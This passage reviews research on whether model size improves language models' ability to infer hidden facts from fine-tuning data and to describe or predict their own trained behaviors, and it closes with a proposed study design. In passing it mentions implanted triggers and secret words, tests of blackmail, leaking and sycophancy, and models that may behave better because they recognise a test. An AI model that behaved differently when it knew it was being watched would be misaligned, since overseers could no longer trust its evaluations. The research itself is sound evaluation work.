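Given enough paraphrases of the descriptions, even the smallest model recalled them about as well as possible when asked, but its ability to act on them improved much less. Size seems to matter more for using a stated fact than for storing it.

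### Inferring facts from many examples

Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-4 on four of their five tasks, leaving out Functions because of the cost. With the same data and settings, GPT-4 had a higher average score than GPT-3.5 on the test questions for all four tasks. One sentence in their appendix reverses this order, but that looks like a mistake, since it contradicts the main text and the results for individual tasks.

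Treutlein and colleagues conclude that better learning of the training task can't fully explain why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the test questions. On the three tasks other than hidden cities, the two models did about equally well on new items of the kind they had trained on. Better learning could well explain the hidden cities result, though, since GPT-4's distance predictions were off by about 180 kilometers and GPT-3.5's by about 280.

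A model can keep learning after its training score has reached the maximum. In Mixture of Functions, GPT-3.5 was already almost perfect on the training task, so GPT-4 could not score much higher even if it had learned the task more thoroughly.

In the coin experiments, GPT-3.5 could not tell a biased coin from a fair one, while GPT-4 did very well both at this and at deciding how to bet. But GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at stating how biased a coin was. Treutlein and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's advantage to its better general reasoning, which would mean that the larger model made better use of the bias it had learned.

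The coins also show how little data some of these comparisons rest on. The researchers could tell which bias a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. That is 92 percent against 100 percent, which sounds like an improvement, but it comes down to two misses among 32 models. If misses were equally likely for both kinds of model, the probability that both would fall among the 24 GPT-3.5 models is

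(24 × 23 / 2) / (32 × 31 / 2) = 276/496 ≈ 0.56

GPT-4 would therefore be more likely than not to have a perfect record even if it were no better than GPT-3.5. The other tasks also used few GPT-4 models. Cities and parities each had five, compared with ten for GPT-3.5, and Mixture of Functions had ten, compared with twenty.

Some differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from how they answer. In Parity Learning, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models often gave invalid answers, such as a number when the answer should have been "True" or "False". Invalid answers lower the score of a model that may have learned the right value, so the researchers counted only valid answers in their overall comparison, which makes it fairer to GPT-3.5. In Mixture of Functions, before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 picked the correct number of functions from five options about 20 percent of the time. GPT-4 did so much less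 often, so the same score after fine-tuning would have meant a bigger change for GPT-4.

*Connecting the Dots* also compares two sizes within one model family, with mixed results. The researchers trained ten copies of Llama 3 8B and ten of Llama 3 70B on Parity Learning. The 8B models were better at stating a variable's value, while the 70B models were better at using it, either to complete a piece of text or to predict which of two words a program would print. In the coin result, the larger model's advantage was also in using what it had learned. But both sizes had the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and a rate that suits one size may not suit the other.

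*Out-of-Context Abduction* offers weak evidence that the abilities grow with model size. GPT-4o connected German replies with the chatbot Pangolin and GPT-4o mini did not, but GPT-4o failed with the other two chatbots.

Treutlein and colleagues themselves say only that the ability may improve with scale, and they call for a careful study within a single family.

### Describing a trained behavior

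Models smaller than frontier models can describe a simple trait they have learned. The smallest model that Bozoukov and colleagues tested, Gemma 2 9B, gave only accurate answers about its risk-taking. When they trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on risky choices for their comparison of vectors, 92 to 100 percent of its answers about risk were accurate. Since the 9B model already gets everything right, a larger model can't do noticeably better, and the risk questions are too easy to show any effect of size.

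The scores for insecure code and the two secret words were lower, although those models were larger than Gemma 2 9B. Task difficulty explains this much better than a decline in self-knowledge as models grow, because naming a secret word is harder than choosing between "risk" and "safety". The training also differed, with a learning rate more than ten times as high for risk as for insecure code.

All of these models had at least 9 billion weights, so the experiments don't show how small a model can be and still describe its behavior. A size effect might be easy to find among models of 1 to 4 billion weights, because the risk questions may not be easy for models that small.

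Two experiments allow rough comparisons between OpenAI's models and their cheaper versions. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was hardly better than GPT-4o mini at reporting the preferences of invented characters. In Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 seemed to track its own changes better than its smaller versions did.

This difference may not be an effect of size, because training did not change the three models' behavior by the same amount. Training on correct trivia answers made GPT-4.1 much less harmful but barely changed GPT-4.1 mini, so only the full-size model had a large improvement to report. A fair comparison of their self-knowledge would require copies of each model whose behavior had changed equally.

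### Predicting behavior that nobody implanted

The most recent evidence on size comes from tests that Blandfort and Pawar ran between June and August 2026. They compared six smaller models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning before the answer. Two of the six, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, are still large models. The other four were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7 Plus, all with a low level of reasoning.

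The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured behavior. The last row covers predictions that a model made about itself with the exact test items. It shows how much better those predictions fit the model's own behavior than they fit the behavior of the smaller models.

| Source of the prediction | Smaller models | Frontier, no reasoning | Frontier, low reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
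| The model on itself, from a description | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| The model on itself, with the exact items | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact items | +0.30 | +0.17 | +0.34 |
| Other models' measured behavior | +0.56 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Better fit to its own behavior | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.03 |

With reasoning enabled, the frontier models predicted their own behavior somewhat better than the smaller models predicted theirs. But they also did a little better when asked about AI agents in general, and their predictions fit their own behavior hardly better than they fit the smaller models' behavior. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that frontier models have a better theory of how AI assistants behave, but no more information about themselves in particular.

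The averages in the table cover different tests for different models, because some models behaved the same way in every situation of a test, which left no differences to predict. The main comparison therefore uses only four tests, on demographic bias, exam accuracy, sycophancy and picking wrong answers for points. On these tests, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller models (95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17). With the exact items, the correlations were +0.36 for the frontier models and +0.32 for the smaller models.

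Blandfort and Pawar did not find a difference, but their result falls well short of showing that there is none. Before looking at the results, they chose 0.05 as the largest advantage they would treat as negligible. The upper end of their interval is 0.15 above the estimate. For the upper end to fall to 0.05 with the estimate unchanged, that distance would have to shrink to 0.03, a fifth of its current size. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so this would take roughly 25 times as many independent measurements.

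The four tests are also not ideal for finding self-knowledge. Only about 4 percent of the measurable variation in exam accuracy, and about 10 percent in choosing wrong answers to earn points, was specific to a model, which left little for self-knowledge to predict. For demographic bias the share was about 76 percent, but after dropping the noisiest measurements, the researchers could compare only three smaller models and two frontier ones.

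Frontier models often behaved too well for the other tests to measure what they knew about their own behavior. In the test of blackmail, leaking and similar behavior, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in 24 situations with 20 attempts at each. A model that says it would never do this is right about the test, but a correlation can't capture that accuracy because the model's behavior never varies. Blandfort and Pawar add that the models may have recognized that they were being tested, so they may not behave as well elsewhere.

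The researchers also replaced the two groups with a continuous measure, each model's accuracy on their exam questions. More accurate models tended to give better self-reports, with a correlation of +0.48 and a p-value of about 0.12. With twelve entries, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true correlation were 0.48, a study would need about 32 independent models for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and the twelve entries came from only nine models. For predictions made with the exact items, the correlation was only +0.04, so the result for self-reports may well be noise, but it is worth checking with more models.

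The frontier models might have done better with different prompts, because Blandfort and Pawar chose the settings for each method using only the six smaller models. To check how much this could matter, they calculated how much each model would have gained from its own best setting. For self-reports, the average gain was 0.07 and the largest was 0.28. They argue that better settings would not reveal a large frontier advantage. But they measured these gains on the smaller models, so the check gives little direct evidence about Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5. A gain of 0.07 would also be larger than the 0.02 difference between the frontier and smaller models.

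Other kinds of introspection may still improve with capability. Blandfort and Pawar mention research at Anthropic in which more capable models were better at noticing a concept that researchers had added to their activations. Larger models could get better at this without getting better at predicting tendencies that span many conversations.

### What else changes with size

Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same settings, but the two models may not have received the same training. Users of OpenAI's service set a learning-rate multiplier, but the company doesn't disclose the base rate. It may also use different fine-tuning methods for different models. The researchers chose the settings in early trials on GPT-3.5 alone, which would normally favor GPT-3.5, so their comparison may understate GPT-4's advantage.

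Berglund and colleagues likewise used one multiplier for all four sizes of GPT-3. They had picked it for an earlier, simpler version of the task and did not retune it. It is harder to say which size this helped.

With open models, researchers control the training, but they have to decide what to keep constant. A rank-r adapter on a d × d layer trains 2rd numbers, while the layer itself has d² weights. The adapter's share is

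2rd / d² = 2r/d

A rank-64 adapter has 3.2 percent as many parameters as the d-by-d weight matrix it modifies when d is 4,000, and 1.6 percent when d is 8,000. A wider model therefore gets a relatively smaller adapter at the same rank, and needs a higher rank to keep the percentage the same. This probably doesn't matter much for risk-taking, since even rank 1 was enough, but it could matter for a model that has to learn 19 functions at once.

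The choice of layers could matter more. Gemma 3 12B could identify Tokyo only when Wang and colleagues trained one of a few middle layers. Larger models usually have more layers, and the best ones to train may be in a different place. If researchers trained all the layers of a small model and a large model, and only the small one could name the city, the large one might still have succeeded with an adapter on the right layer.

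The difficulty of the test can also create or hide an effect. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is σ(a − d), where a is its ability, d is now the difficulty of the question and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Give a small model an ability of 2 and a large one an ability of 4:

easy question (d = −2): σ(4) ≈ 0.98 and σ(6) ≈ 1.00

hard question (d = 3): σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73

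The difference in ability is the same in both lines, but the gap in scores is about 2 percentage points on one test and 46 on the other. For models with 9 billion weights or more, the risk questions are like the easy question, so their results are uninformative about the effect of size. The two-document chatbot test was probably too hard for every model that took it, which would make its results just as uninformative.

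### A study that could isolate the effect of size

A better study would use one family of open models in at least four sizes, for example from 1 to 70 billion parameters. All the models should have been pretrained on the same text and gone through the same later training. This rules out some families, because developers sometimes train their small models on the outputs of their large ones, and a small model could pick up habits of self-description that way.

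The researchers would search for the best learning rate, adapter rank and layers at each model size, with the same number of trials for every size. They could set aside some hidden facts for choosing the settings and test the models on others. They shouldn't choose settings by performance on the training task, since a model can predict distances well and still be unable to name the city.

They would also have to compare models that had learned the training task equally well. One way is to save copies of each model throughout training and pick those with the same prediction error on examples of the task that were not used in training. Prediction error is a better measure than accuracy because it can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100 percent. For models trained to take risks, the matched copies should gamble equally often on new choices.

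The tests should range from easy to hard, so that each model size faces some level that is neither trivial nor impossible. Parity Learning can be made harder by adding variables, since four allow 16 possible assignments and ten allow 1,024. The coin task could start with biases of 0.5 and 0.9 and move toward 0.7 and 0.8, which are harder to tell apart. The self-report questions could start with whether a model prefers risk, then move to how often it gambles, and finally to which phrase triggers the gambling.

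Each model should also answer the same questions with the fact in its prompt, as in the comparison by Berglund and colleagues. If a large model is better at saying what people eat in City 50337 even when the prompt says that the city is Paris, part of its advantage doesn't come from inferring the city. For self-reports, the prompt could state the trained behavior, for example that the model gambles in 70 percent of its choices. A model that can't turn this statement into a sensible rating would also fail the ordinary test, regardless of its self-knowledge.

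Researchers need to ask models of every size about AI agents in general, because two models could rate themselves the same even if one of them has mostly changed its rating of all AI agents. Suppose risk training raises an 8-billion-weight model's rating of its own risk-taking by 60 points and its rating of AI agents in general by 50. In a 70-billion-weight model, the two ratings rise by 60 and 10. A study that asked each model only about itself would find no effect of size, even though the part of the change specific to the model is 10 points in the small model and 50 in the large one.

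The number of training runs matters as well. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 70 to 90 percent between two sizes, researchers need about 59 runs of each:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.2² ≈ 59

Treutlein and colleagues had 24 and 8 runs in their largest comparison. Researchers would need fewer runs if they measured the probability a model assigns to the right answer instead of counting successes and failures, or if they tested for a trend across four or more model sizes. With small adapters, many research groups can afford 59 runs of an 8-billion-weight model, but the same number at 70 billion would be expensive, and few groups outside the companies can fine-tune a frontier model at all.
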